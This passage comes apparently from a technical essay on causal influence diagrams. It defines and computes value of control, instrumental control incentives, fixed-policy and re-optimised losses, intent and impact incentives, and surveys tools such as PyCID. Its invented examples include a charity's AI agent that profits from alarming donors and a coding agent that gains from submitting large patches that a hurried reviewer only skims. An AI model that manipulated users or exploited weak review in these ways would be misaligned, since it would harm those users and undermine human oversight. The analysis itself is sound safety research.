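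A result as strong as Meek's cannot hold for the value of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a sunny day Mr Jones gets a utility of 10 from watering the grass and 0 from leaving it dry, while on a rainy day he gets 6 from watering and 5 from not watering. He should water in any weather, so improving the forecast is worth nothing to him. This remains true if the 6 becomes 5.9 or the 10 becomes 9. The forecast therefore passes the test, but its value of control is zero across a range of models. A result like Meek's may still hold for instrumental control incentives, whose definition only requires two expected utilities to differ. Even then, it would show only that the incentive is rarely zero, and the gain could still be as small as 0.01 clicks.

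A failed test therefore rules out the incentive in that diagram, so the analyst has to calculate only if the test is passed. The test doesn't show whether the diagram itself is right, which depends partly on which part of the system the analyst treats as the agent.

### Why the arrows have to be causal

The tests also assume that every arrow represents a direct cause and that no arrow is missing. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* uses two models to show what can happen otherwise, and Carey's thesis gives their functions. In both models, the agent chooses D, which is 0 or 1, and another variable, W, takes the same value.

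| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | W + D | 2 × D |
| Arrow from W to utility? | Yes | No |
| Utility if the agent chooses 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Utility if the agent chooses 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility if the agent chooses 1 but W responds as if it had chosen 0 | 1 | 2 |

Any policy produces the same joint distribution of D, W and utility in both models. But W has an instrumental control incentive in the first and none in the second. If the first model describes the real system and an analyst draws the second diagram, the test will wrongly clear W. (Everitt and colleagues state that W also has positive value of control in the first model. That is true only if W can exceed 1, since otherwise the agent already gets the maximum of 2.)

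The same problem could arise with a recommender. Suppose that in its logs, political posts are always followed by both agitation and extra clicks. The agitation may cause the extra clicks, or the posts may cause both separately. An experiment that varies only the posts can't distinguish these explanations, because agitation changes whenever the posts do. Someone would have to vary the user's mood independently of the posts, or have other grounds for believing one explanation.

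Reversing an arrow can distort the result as much as omitting one. In the appendix's other pair of models, utility is W + D, and W always equals another variable, Y. The models differ only in which of the two causes the other, so their records would look the same. Suppose W and Y both equal 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The agent does best by choosing D = 1, so V* is 1.5. If Y causes W, an agent that controlled Y could keep both at 1 and get 2, so Y's value of control is 0.5. If W causes Y, controlling Y doesn't affect W, so Y's value of control is zero.

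Decision analysts often used a weaker standard that requires only the effects of decisions to be causal. All four of these diagrams meet that standard, so an influence diagram taken from an older decision analysis may be unsuitable for these tests. Carey and colleagues also cite an argument by Miller and others that inferring incentives requires causal assumptions.

Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't generally solve the problem. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, note that observational data usually fit more than one causal diagram, and they give an example in which the records are misleading. Doctors give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and another to everyone else. None of the older patients recover, while some of the others do, so the second treatment looks better. But the older patients don't recover because of their age, and the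 first treatment is actually better. If giving everyone the second treatment would cure 30% of patients, giving everyone the first would cure 40%. An analyst whose diagram left out age would choose the worse treatment.

An analyst who is unsure about an arrow between two variables should usually include it. An extra arrow can add paths and lead to an unnecessary calculation, but it can't make a variable fail either test. Leaving out a real arrow can make a variable fail a test even though the agent has an incentive to control it.

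Arrows into the decision are an exception, because an extra observation can make another one nonrequisite. If the graph wrongly showed the recommender observing users' original opinions directly, its model of those opinions would become nonrequisite. The test would then rule out value of control for the model, even though the real recommender relies on it and could gain a lot from a more accurate one. The instrumental-control test avoids this problem because it never uses arrows into the decision.

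## Measuring the control an agent already uses

For a variable that passes the graphical test, the definition of an instrumental control incentive gives the analyst two expected utilities to compare. To turn that comparison into an amount, the analyst also has to choose which alternative decision to compare with and whether the agent may adapt.

### The definition

Carey and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test scores directly and also through attendance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an in-person lecture leads to an average score of 60. Going online adds 10 points because students can replay the lecture, and subtracts 2 because fewer attend. If the lecturer cares only about scores, the best choice is to go online, and V* is 68. If the lecture were online but attendance stayed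 at its in-person level, the average would be 70.

In the 2021 wording of Everitt and colleagues, a variable X has an instrumental control incentive in a decision context pa if, for every optimal policy π\*,

E_π\*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π\*[U | pa].

A decision context is one set of values for everything the agent observes before choosing. The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects in that context. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if it behaved the same way but X alone responded as if the agent had taken decision d. For the lecturer, with d as "in person", the two sides are 70 and 68, so attendance has an instrumental control incentive.

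Statisticians call the left side minus the right side a natural indirect effect. It is the change in expected utility when a decision's influence is altered only along the paths through one variable. Changing only attendance to its in-person level raises the average score by 2. Changing only the format, with attendance kept at its online level, lowers it by 10. Here the two effects sum to −8, the full effect of switching from online to in person, but such effects don't always sum to the full effect.

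### Three wordings that can disagree

The 2021 formula contains a decision d with no rule for choosing it. The formula can't be required to hold for every d, because substituting the decision the agent actually takes changes nothing. Carey and colleagues' 2020 wording is explicit that, for every optimal policy, the two sides must differ for some context with positive probability and some alternative decision. The context and the alternative may vary from one optimal policy to another.

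This matters when several policies are optimal. Suppose an agent sends a parcel to depot A or depot B, a courier automatically goes to the same depot, and the agent gets 1 if parcel and courier meet and 0 otherwise. Either choice is optimal. If the agent always picks A, sending the courier where decision B would have sent them lowers utility to 0. The same is true with A and B swapped, so there is an incentive to control the courier's location under the 2020 wording. But no single decision d lowers utility under both policies, so if the analyst fixes d in advance, there is no such incentive under the 2021 wording.

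*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) restates the definition with "there exists d" but without the decision context, so its version averages over everything the agent might observe. Effects in different contexts can then cancel. For example, political posts might always be a recommender's best choice because of their direct appeal, while their effect on opinions adds 2 clicks on weekdays and removes 2 at weekends. If the recommender sees equal numbers of users in each period, the average effect through opinions is zero, so there is an incentive under the 2020 wording but not under the averaged one.

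### Published measures that come close

All three wordings give only a yes-or-no answer, and later work such as *MONA* uses the concept in that form. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a quantitative version, though several papers measure related quantities.

The closest measure comes from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), which scores how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of some goal defined over chosen variables. One of its theorems shows that if the variables between a decision and a target d-separate the two, the decision appears at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. The paper connects this result to instrumental control incentives, but the score doesn't measure how much an agent gains from its influence. If every payoff were ten times larger, an optimal agent could behave as before and get the same score, although it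 would gain ten times as much.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for agents that act over many steps, and treats a persistently high quotient as a sign of commitment to a goal. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether language-model agents take shortcuts that their instructions don't mention. Two of its test conditions permit the same action, but the action is useful in only one of them, so comparing the two shows whether usefulness changes what the model does. This measures the model's propensity rather than the size of the incentive, since a model may ignore a large incentive or act on a tiny one.

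*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) defines an "incentive elasticity". Experimenters raise or lower one of an agent's rewards, typically by 25%, on randomly chosen tasks and measure how the return on investment changes. The elasticity measures how strongly performance responds to a reward, but not how much of the agent's utility comes through a particular variable.

An older graded measure comes from work on moral responsibility. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) base an agent's degree of blame for an outcome on how much its action raised the probability of that outcome compared with an alternative action. They reduce the blame if the alternative was burdensome. Their measure, too, leaves out what the agent gained through the outcome.

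The two losses defined next are therefore built naturally from the definition of an instrumental control incentive, but they are not established measures, so anyone who quotes one should also give its formula.

### Two losses

Let r be the reference decision, the ordinary or inactive decision against which the analyst measures the agent's influence. X_r is the value X would take if the agent had chosen r. Then

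fixed-policy loss = V* − E_π\*[U_{X_r}]

re-optimised loss = V* − max_π E_π[U_{X_r}].

Both formulas give X the value it would have under the reference decision and leave the agent's other influences unchanged. The first formula keeps the agent's original optimal policy, while the second uses the best policy given this change to X. Path-specific objectives use the same construction to define a training goal, so that the agent is trained as if it could not influence some variable.

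Suppose a charity's AI agent chooses which of three letters to send to a donor to maximise the average donation. The table gives invented averages in dollars.

| Letter | Donor's mood afterwards | Donation if calm | Donation if alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter (reference) | Calm | 4 | 5 |
| Informative letter | Calm | 7 | 7 |
| Alarming letter | Alarmed | 2 | 10 |

The agent sends the alarming letter and gets 10. If the donor stayed calm, as after the newsletter, the same letter would bring in 2, so the fixed-policy loss for the donor's mood is 8. But an agent that could adapt would switch to the informative letter and get 7, so the re-optimised loss is 3.

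The re-optimised loss can never exceed the fixed-policy loss. The old policy π\* is one of the policies the agent may choose when it adapts, so

max_π E_π[U_{X_r}] ≥ E_π\*[U_{X_r}],

and subtracting the larger number from V* leaves the smaller loss.

The re-optimised loss also can't exceed the agent's advantage over the reference decision, which for the charity is 10 − 4 = 6. This is because, with X held at its response to r, the agent could choose r every time and get the reference decision's ordinary expected utility. The fixed-policy loss has no such limit, and here it is 8. Part of that 8 comes from the agent still sending the alarming letter when it no longer alarms donors, which does worse than sending the newsletter, so the 8 dollars should not be read as the agent's gain from alarming donors.

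The analyst also cannot divide the advantage neatly between the two routes. The agent loses 8 if the donor's alarm is removed, and 5 if the donor stays alarmed but the newsletter's wording is used instead. These losses add up to 13, more than twice the advantage of 6, because the effect of the wording depends on the donor's mood.

If every path from the decision to utility runs through X, the two losses are equal, because holding X at X_r stops the decision from affecting utility. The agent then loses its whole advantage over r, whichever policy it follows.

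The fixed-policy loss predicts how much performance will drop if a team blocks one channel of influence in a finished system without retraining it. A team that wants to know what training will favour should use the re-optimised loss instead, since training would probably find the informative letter. Like the wizard's fee, the re-optimised loss is also the most utility the agent would give up to keep its influence over X.

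When several policies are optimal, the fixed-policy loss, unlike the re-optimised loss, depends on which one the agent follows. With depot A as the reference, the fixed-policy loss for the courier's location is 0 if the agent's policy is to use A and 1 if it is to use B. The re-optimised loss is 0 in both cases, because an agent whose courier always goes to A can send the parcel there. An analyst who reports a fixed-policy loss should therefore identify the policy or give the range across all optimal policies.

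### Choosing the reference decision

Trying every alternative decision and reporting the largest loss would avoid the need to choose a reference, but it would make nearly any influence look valuable, because an AI agent almost always has some disastrous option. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar problem with praise. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, comparing Bob's inaction with every alternative would give him full credit for Tom's survival, because he could have shot Tom. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare praiseworthy acts with a default action, which is usually doing nothing.

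The choice of reference can even reverse the sign of a loss. In another of their examples, a philanthropist named Daniel gets 1 unit of utility for each school or clinic he supports and pays 1 unit in overhead for running a programme. The first programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a utility of 8. The second supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a utility of 6. Doing nothing gives 0, so Daniel chooses the first programme. The definitions above give these losses:

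| Reference decision | Schools: fixed-policy loss | Schools: re-optimised loss | Clinics: fixed-policy loss | Clinics: re-optimised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second programme | 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

Daniel gains from his effect on clinics compared with doing nothing, but his choice leaves him with one clinic fewer than the second programme would. Both figures are correct, so a loss is hard to interpret without knowing which decision it is measured against.

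Doing nothing isn't always the best reference either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, or do nothing. Each life is worth 10 to this person, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. Saving George gives 9 and saving Tom and Jim gives 8.5, so the person saves George. Compared with doing nothing, the effect on the shoes is worth 0, since they stay clean either way. Compared with saving Tom and Jim, the fixed-policy loss for the shoes is 10.5, which shows that the person was avoiding ruining them. The re-optimised loss is only 0.5, because someone whose shoes were already ruined would save Tom and Jim and get 8.5.

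In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference actions include what society regards as the moral choice. For an AI system, that might be filing a report it should have filed or requesting permission it should have requested. Calculating the losses relative to both that action and inaction will help show whether the system is avoiding something it ought to do.

### Control in use and control that is missing

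The value of control and the two losses are independent, as two small models show. In the first, the agent chooses 0 or 1, X copies the decision, and utility equals X. The agent chooses 1, so V* is 1. Full control of X couldn't raise utility above 1, so the value of control is 0. But with 0 as the reference decision, both losses are 1, because all of the agent's utility comes through X.

In the second model, the agent gets 1 if the weather is good and 0 if it is bad. Each has probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so V* is 0.5. An agent that controlled the weather would get 1, so the value of control is 0.5. Both losses are 0, because the weather under the reference decision is the same as the actual weather. Mr Jones, the gardener in an example from Everitt, Fox and colleagues, is in the same position.

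Most real cases fall in between. Suppose in the first model X copies a decision of 1 only 80% of the time and is otherwise 0. V* is then 0.8, the value of control is 0.2 and both losses are 0.8. The value of control and the re-optimised loss always add up to the difference in expected utility between an agent with full control of X and one with X fixed at its reference response, which is 1 in this model. A system upgrade could turn most of the 0.2 into control that the agent uses, so a low loss today is weak reassurance about a variable with a high value of control.

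### Several variables at once

The loss for a set of variables need not equal the sum of their separate losses. Carey describes a combination lock that opens only if two digits are both 9. Opening it is worth 1. If the reference is to leave both digits at 0, each digit has a loss of 1, and the pair also has a loss of 1, although the separate losses sum to 2.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose an agent sends the same request by email and by phone, and either is enough to get it approved. If the email is held at "not sent", the phone call still gets the approval, and if the call is held at "not made", the email does, so each loss is 0. Holding both prevents the approval. An analyst who checked delicate variables one at a time could conclude that the agent gains from none of them. Carey's thesis defines instrumental control incentives for sets of variables, and the losses extend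 to sets in the same way.

In the lock example, one decision can also affect the incentive at another. The agent's influence over the second digit is worth 1 if it sets the first digit to 9, but nothing if it sets the first digit to 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever the second digit is. So when an agent makes several decisions, the loss at one depends on the policy the analyst assumes for the others.

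### When influence costs the agent something

The lecturer's fixed-policy loss for attendance is 68 − 70 = −2. Going online adds 10 points directly and loses 2 through lower attendance, so the lecturer would do better if going online did not affect attendance. Attendance still meets the definition of an instrumental control incentive, which requires only that the two expected utilities differ.

Informal descriptions often miss that an agent's control over a variable can lower expected utility as well as raise it. Carey's thesis introduces instrumental control incentives as present where an agent can influence a variable "and thereby increase the expected utility". Ward and colleagues more carefully describe an optimal policy as one that would "benefit (or suffer)" from gaining control over the variable through its decision. A reader who knows only that a variable has an instrumental control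 incentive can't tell whether the control helps or hurts, and a table of absolute values would hide this too.

A negative re-optimised loss means that the agent would do better if it could stop affecting X. The lecturer would give up as much as 2 points to go online without losing attendance. The value of controlling attendance is therefore at least 2 points, because a lecturer who controlled it could keep it at its in-person level. Attendance still falls when the lecturer goes online, so a negative loss doesn't mean that X is safe, only that the agent has no reason to make attendance fall further.

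The two losses can have opposite signs, because an agent's current strategy can depend heavily on an influence it would be better off without. Suppose the charity's agent could also phone donors. A call would bring in 12 dollars from a calm donor but only 3 from an alarmed one, and the call itself alarms people. The agent therefore still sends the alarming letter, so V* is still 10 and the fixed-policy loss is still 8. If donors stayed calm whatever the agent did, it would phone them and get 12, so the re-optimised loss is 10 − 12 = −2.

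### Intent

The losses measure how much an agent gains from an effect, while intent concerns whether the effect was a reason for its choice. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella, because Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis wouldn't plant the bomb if Rufus were certain to die anyway, but he still would if Sibella were, so he intends to affect only whether Rufus dies. In general, an agent intends to affect a variable if another action would be at least as good for the agent when the variable is guaranteed to take the value it has under the chosen action. If the agent has several reasons, the analyst may need to guarantee several variables at once, but must leave out any that aren't necessary.

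Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also defined an intention to bring about a particular outcome, which had to be the best outcome possible under the agent's policy. Ward and colleagues showed that, under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome it can't cause. Suppose a recommender earns the most when users fall asleep with the app running, but it can't make them fall asleep. The definition implies that the recommender intends people to "watch" only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues instead defined intention so that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world.

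Carey calls this kind of intent additive and introduces a subtractive kind. Let π′ be a worse policy than π\*, and let Z be a set of variables that includes X. The agent intends to influence X if the relevant inequality holds for Z and for no smaller set within Z:

- **Additive intent:** E_π′[U_{Z_π\*}] ≥ E_π\*[U]. The worse policy would do as well as the optimal one if it had the optimal policy's effect on Z.
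- **Subtractive intent:** E_π\*[U_{Z_π′}] ≤ E_π′[U]. The optimal policy would do as badly as the worse one if it had only the worse policy's effect on Z.

If π′ always takes the reference decision and Z contains only X, the subtractive inequality requires the fixed-policy loss to be at least as large as the agent's advantage over the reference. The charity's agent meets this condition, since its loss of 8 exceeds its advantage of 6. It doesn't meet the additive condition, because an alarmed donor who received the newsletter would give 5 dollars, not 10. So the agent intends to alarm the donor in the subtractive sense but not in the additive sense.

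Whether the agent has additive intent also depends on how much detail the analyst includes in the diagram. Suppose the diagram had a separate node for what the donor reads, between the letter and the donation. Guaranteeing both the alarming text and the alarm would make the newsletter as good as the alarming letter, but guaranteeing only one of them wouldn't. The agent would then have additive intent to alarm the donor, although nothing about the charity had changed. The extra node doesn't change either loss.

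Intent gives the right result for the lecturer, who doesn't intend lower attendance because neither inequality makes it a reason for going online. But intent is a yes-or-no concept, and it depends on a model of what the agent believes. An agent that wrongly believed alarm raised donations would intend to alarm people even if the true loss were zero or negative.

Ward and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. The tester guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent is supposed to collect a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far end kept running to the end when experimenters put the coin in front of it, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Agents trained with coins in varied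 places did change their behaviour.

The same test is harder to interpret with language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or the new wording may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. In either case, the intervention would have changed more than the outcome it was supposed to guarantee.

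### Side effects and impact incentives

Some harmful effects bring the agent no gain or loss. If a campus café gets fewer customers whenever the lecture is online, and the café has no effect on test scores, both losses for the café's takings are zero. Carey's impact incentive covers such cases. A variable has an impact incentive if, under every optimal policy, it ends up more than a chosen distance from the value it would have had under a baseline policy. The graphical test requires the decision to affect both the variable and utility, but does not require a path from the variable to utility.

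The size of an impact incentive is therefore the distance the agent moves X, while the losses measure how much the agent gains by moving it. An agent may move X a long way for no benefit, as the lecturer does with the café, or gain a great deal from a slight push. A designer needs the distance to assess harm to X, and the losses to assess the risk that a more capable agent will push harder.

One way to limit side effects is to subtract a penalty from the agent's utility when X moves away from its baseline. Carey points out that this can give the agent an instrumental control incentive on X that it didn't have before. The sign of the loss shows whether the agent's influence on X raises or lowers its utility. Suppose the lecturer loses 3 points if the café's takings fall. Going online is still best, V* falls to 65, and both losses for the takings are 65 − 68 = −3. If the penalty were 9 points,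 the lecturer would teach in person and score 60. The fixed-policy loss would be 0, because the café would already be at its baseline. The re-optimised loss would be 60 − 68 = −8, because the lecturer would score 8 points more if they could go online without hurting the café.

Whether an effect counts as a side effect can depend on how the analyst models the agent. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, the state that follows its action can have an instrumental control incentive. If the analyst treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, its utility is the estimate, which has already been made and so isn't affected by the later state. Both losses for that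 state are then zero, and the agent's influence on it is a side effect. The machine is the same in both models, and Carey notes that any harmful influence may still be finely tuned to its objective.

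## Calculating the quantities

For a model with a few variables, calculating the value of control and the two losses takes a few lines of arithmetic. Larger models need software or simulation. The losses can also depend on facts that no amount of experimental data could establish.

### A procedure for small models

In this invented example, an AI coding agent submits a small or large patch, and a human reviewer then checks or skims it. A small patch earns the agent 5 points if checked and 6 if skimmed. A large patch earns 3 if checked and 10 if skimmed. The agent may get any of three kinds of reviewer, and it can't tell which.

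| Reviewer | Share of reviewers | Given a small patch | Given a large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 50% | Checks | Checks |
| Hurried | 30% | Checks | Skims |
| Careless | 20% | Skims | Skims |

The variable of interest, X, is whether the reviewer checks or skims. X's random input is the kind of reviewer, and the reference decision is a small patch.

1. **Solve the model as it stands.** A small patch earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2 points on average, and a large one earns 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. The agent submits a large patch, so V* is 6.5.
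2. **Turn X into a decision.** Delete X's rule and let the agent choose X too. Keep the arrows into X, which now show what the agent knows when it makes this choice. Here it knows only the size of the patch.
3. **Solve again and subtract V\*.** The best combination is a large patch and a skim, which earns 10. The value of control is 10 − 6.5 = 3.5. For the value of do, delete the arrows into X before solving. The answer here is again 3.5, because the agent prefers a skim for either size.
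4. **Run the original model with the reference decision.** Do this for every setting of the random inputs and record X each time. Thorough and hurried reviewers check the small patch, and careless ones skim it.
5. **Run it again with the same random inputs and the original optimal policy, but force X to its recorded value.** The large patch now earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, so the fixed-policy loss is 6.5 − 4.4 = 2.1.
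6. **Keep the recorded values of X and find the best policy for them.** A small patch earns 5.2, which beats 4.4, so the re-optimised loss is 6.5 − 5.2 = 1.3. The policy may use only the agent's usual observations, and not the recorded values.

Software that solves ordinary influence diagrams can also do steps 4 to 6. The analyst adds the random inputs as nodes, then makes a second copy of every variable on the way from the decision to X. The copied decision is fixed at the reference decision, and the arrows that left X now leave the copied X. The original variables and their copies share the same random inputs. Carey uses a diagram of this kind, called a twin graph, to illustrate nested counterfactuals.

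### How many rules there are to try

If X has k possible values and its causes have m combinations of values, there are k^m deterministic rules for X. The reviewer model has 2² = 4 rules. If reviewers had three levels of care, which depended on two patch sizes, five grades of author and the day of the week, m would be 2 × 5 × 7 = 70 and there would be 3⁷⁰ ≈ 2.5 × 10³³ rules.

Randomised rules don't make the search any larger. For a policy π and a rule g, expected utility is

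E_π[U_g] = Σ_v U(v) · π(d | o) · g(x | pa) · ∏ P(w | pa_w).

The sum covers every combination v of values for all the variables. In each combination, d is the decision, o is what the agent observes, x is the value of X, and pa lists the values of X's causes. The final product contains the probability of each remaining variable w given its causes. The sum is a weighted average over deterministic rules g when π is fixed, and over deterministic policies π when g is fixed, so some deterministic pair does at least as well as any randomised pair.

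The analyst can often avoid trying every rule. In the income tax example, Shachter and Heckerman point out that the best tax for one income doesn't depend on the tax for another, so the analyst can choose the tax for each income separately. This approach takes k × m comparisons, or 210 for the larger reviewer model.

The search also splits into two steps when X comes after the agent's decision and X's causes include that decision and everything the agent observed. The analyst first finds the best value of X for each combination of causes, and then the best policy given those values. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes the general condition, called solubility. A diagram is soluble if its decisions can be ordered so that the analyst can always find the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules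 for earlier ones.

### When X and the agent see different things

The forecast example isn't soluble because the forecast's rule can use demand, which the business can't see. The best way to read the forecast therefore depends on its rule, and the best rule depends on how the business reads it. Turning the forecast into a decision produces a limited-memory influence diagram, in which information available at one decision need not be available at later ones. Lauritzen and Nilsson's *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001) introduced these diagrams and a method called single policy updating, which improves one rule at a time while holding the others fixed. The method finds the best combination of rules only under certain conditions.

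When those conditions fail, the method can stop too early. Suppose demand is high 80% of the time and the forecast is right 70% of the time at either level of demand. Even after a "low" forecast, high demand is more likely (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, against 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14). The business therefore ignores the forecast and always stocks for high demand, and V* is 0.8. If an analyst starts from this policy and looks for a better forecast rule, all four rules give 0.8, because the business ignores the forecast. No other policy does better under the existing rule either, so the search stops and the analyst calculates a value of control of 0. The correct figure is 0.2, because a business that followed a perfect forecast would always stock correctly, which raises the value from 0.8 to 1.

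A search that stops early can only understate the value of control, so for a delicate variable the error is falsely reassuring. *Methods for evaluating decision problems with limited information* (Nilsson and Höhle) examines how good such stopping points are and proposes three other methods, including a greedy search and simulated annealing. The greedy search always makes the single most profitable change, so it would get stuck on the forecast in the same way. Simulated annealing can escape because it sometimes accepts a change that makes things worse. Repeating the search from several different rules for X is a precaution that takes less computation. In this example, starting from a perfect forecast gives the right answer at once.

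Finding a combination that is guaranteed to be the best is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact methods can still handle problems with far too many combinations to check one by one. Mauá and De Campos (2011), in *Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information*, tested one on randomly generated problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ combinations of rules.

### What the software calculates

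*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python library for causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows, marks the decisions and utilities, and supplies a probability table or a function for every other variable. The library can then find an optimal policy and calculate expected utility, with or without a hard intervention. Among its incentive functions for diagrams with a single decision, those whose names begin with "admits" only test the graph, and the others return a number.

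| Concept | Tests the graph? | Returns an amount? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Yes | Yes |
| Value of control | Yes | Yes |
| Response incentive (every optimal policy reacts to the variable) | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive | Yes | No |

Fox and colleagues listed calculating amounts for the last two as a likely extension once the library supported structural causal models. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* record new functions that calculate the value of information and the value of control, but none for the other two. Causal Incentives' *PyCID* documents version 0.8.2. GitPedia's *Pycid* dates that version to September 2023 and still listed it as the latest release in June 2026. PyCID users who want to calculate the losses therefore have to build the twin graph by hand.

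The forecast with 80% high demand is a useful test for any program before relying on its figure for the value of control. If the program returns 0 instead of 0.2, its search gets stuck when X and the agent's decision are based on different observations. An analyst could also test pyAgrum this way, since it represents both ordinary and limited-memory diagrams, according to *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS*.

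Commercial decision-tree software may use other names. SAS's *VPC Statement* describes a "value of perfect control", the value of being able to choose the outcome of an uncertain stage. This could be the value of do, the value of control, or something larger than both, depending on what the person choosing knows at the time.

### Estimating the quantities by training

A large neural network has too many possible policies to list. If the team has a simulator, it can estimate the value of controlling X by training one agent in the ordinary environment and another in a version where the agent also sets X, then comparing their average scores. The part of the second agent that sets X should receive only X's causes as input. If it receives more, the difference in scores will include the value of the extra information.

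Neither agent will be perfectly trained. If each falls short of the best possible score by some amount, then

estimated value of control = true value of control + shortfall without control − shortfall with control.

Suppose the best possible scores are 100 without control of X and 106 with it, so the true value of control is 6. If the trained agents score 97 without control and 98 with it, the estimate is 1. If they score 92 and 105, it is 13. Underestimates are probably more common, because an agent that also sets X has more to learn. It may also get stuck. For example, an agent that has learned to ignore a forecast has no reason to improve it, and a better forecast doesn't help until the agent starts using it.

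A few simple checks can catch errors in the estimate. The true value of control can't be negative, so a clearly negative estimate means that the second agent needs more training. The team can start that agent from a copy of the first, with X initially following its old rule, then train both for the same additional time. If the score has a known maximum, the value of control can't exceed that maximum minus the first agent's true average score. Sampling noise can also hide a small value of control. If scores vary between sessions with a standard deviation of 5, an average over 10,000 sessions has a margin of error of about 0.1, which is too large to detect a gain of 0.01.

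Calculating the fixed-policy loss requires no further training. The team runs the finished agent in a simulator that forces X to its reference response, and the fall in score is the loss for that agent's policy, which may not be optimal. For the re-optimised loss, the team trains a new agent in the altered simulator. Poor training of this new agent makes the loss look too large, whereas poor training of the original agent makes it look too small. If the new agent scores lower in the altered simulator than the original agent does there, it hasn't finished learning.

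Both losses require the simulator to reuse its random inputs. Setting the same seed may not ensure this, because many programs draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If a large patch triggers one more draw than a small patch, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two runs may end up with different reviewers. Giving each variable its own sequence prevents this.

### What experiments can establish

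If the arrows are causal, experiments can in principle settle V*, the value of do and the value of control. The losses are harder, because they combine X's response to one decision with the rest of the world's response to another. Carey calls questions of this kind "cross-world" and notes that critics object to them because answering them requires assumptions that no experiment can test. Sometimes the diagram itself supplies enough assumptions. Let c stand for the values of all the variables that the decision can't affect, including the agent's observations o. Then the mediation formula gives

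E_π[U_{X_r}] = Σ_{c,d,x} P(c) · π(d | o) · P(x | do(D = r), c) · E[U | do(D = d, X = x), c].

The formula combines X's probabilities from an experiment with the reference decision and utilities from an experiment that sets both the decision and X. In the reviewer example, 20% of reviewers in the first experiment skim small patches. In the second, large patches earn 3 after a check and 10 after a skim. The formula gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4, as in step 5, and the analyst doesn't need to know which reviewers would have behaved differently for a large patch. Subtracting this value from V* gives the fixed-policy loss, while maximising the formula over policies before subtracting gives the re-optimised loss. The guide to DoWhy, PyWhy's causal-inference library, covers how to estimate natural indirect effects, which are the fixed-policy loss with its sign reversed.

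The formula holds under two conditions. First, the analyst must have measured everything outside the decision's influence that affects both X and utility. For example, if deadlines make reviewers skim and also make large patches more valuable, c has to include deadlines. Second, the decision must not affect any other variable that influences both X and, by a separate route, utility. The reviewer model would break this condition if patch size affected whether automated tests passed, and the test results affected both the reviewer's care and the points. Carey cites a 2005 paper by Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl, which showed that experiments cannot determine the answer when a variable is in this position.

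A coin toss shows how large the resulting uncertainty can be. The agent chooses 0 or 1, with 0 as the reference decision. W is a fair coin, and X copies W. Utility is 1 if X equals W and 0 otherwise, plus 0.1 if the agent chooses 1. In one model, the decision does not affect the coin. In the other, choosing 1 turns the coin over, so a toss that would have been heads comes up tails.

| | Coin ignores the decision | Choosing 1 turns the coin over |
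|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads after either decision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V* | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Value of control of X | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of choosing 1 with X held at its response to 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Fixed-policy loss | 0 | 1 |
| Re-optimised loss | 0 | 0.1 |

In the second model, X shows how the coin would have landed after decision 0, and W always shows the opposite. If the agent could adapt, it would choose 0 and lose only the 0.1.

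No experiment can distinguish these models. An experimenter can force any of the three variables and record the others many times, and the frequencies will be the same in both models. The models differ only in how a particular toss would have landed after the other decision, and each toss happens only once. In an intermediate model, where choosing 1 turns over a random 30% of coins, the fixed-policy loss is 0.3. Other percentages give other losses, so the experiments are compatible with any fixed-policy loss from 0 to 1. The mediation formula would give 0.5, which is wrong for both models in the table.

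There are several ways to proceed when the formula doesn't apply.

- **Report a range.** Carey notes that bounds are often available for cross-world quantities. The re-optimised loss always has one, because it can't exceed the agent's advantage over the reference decision, which experiments can measure. In the coin example that advantage is 0.1, so the re-optimised loss lies between 0 and 0.1.
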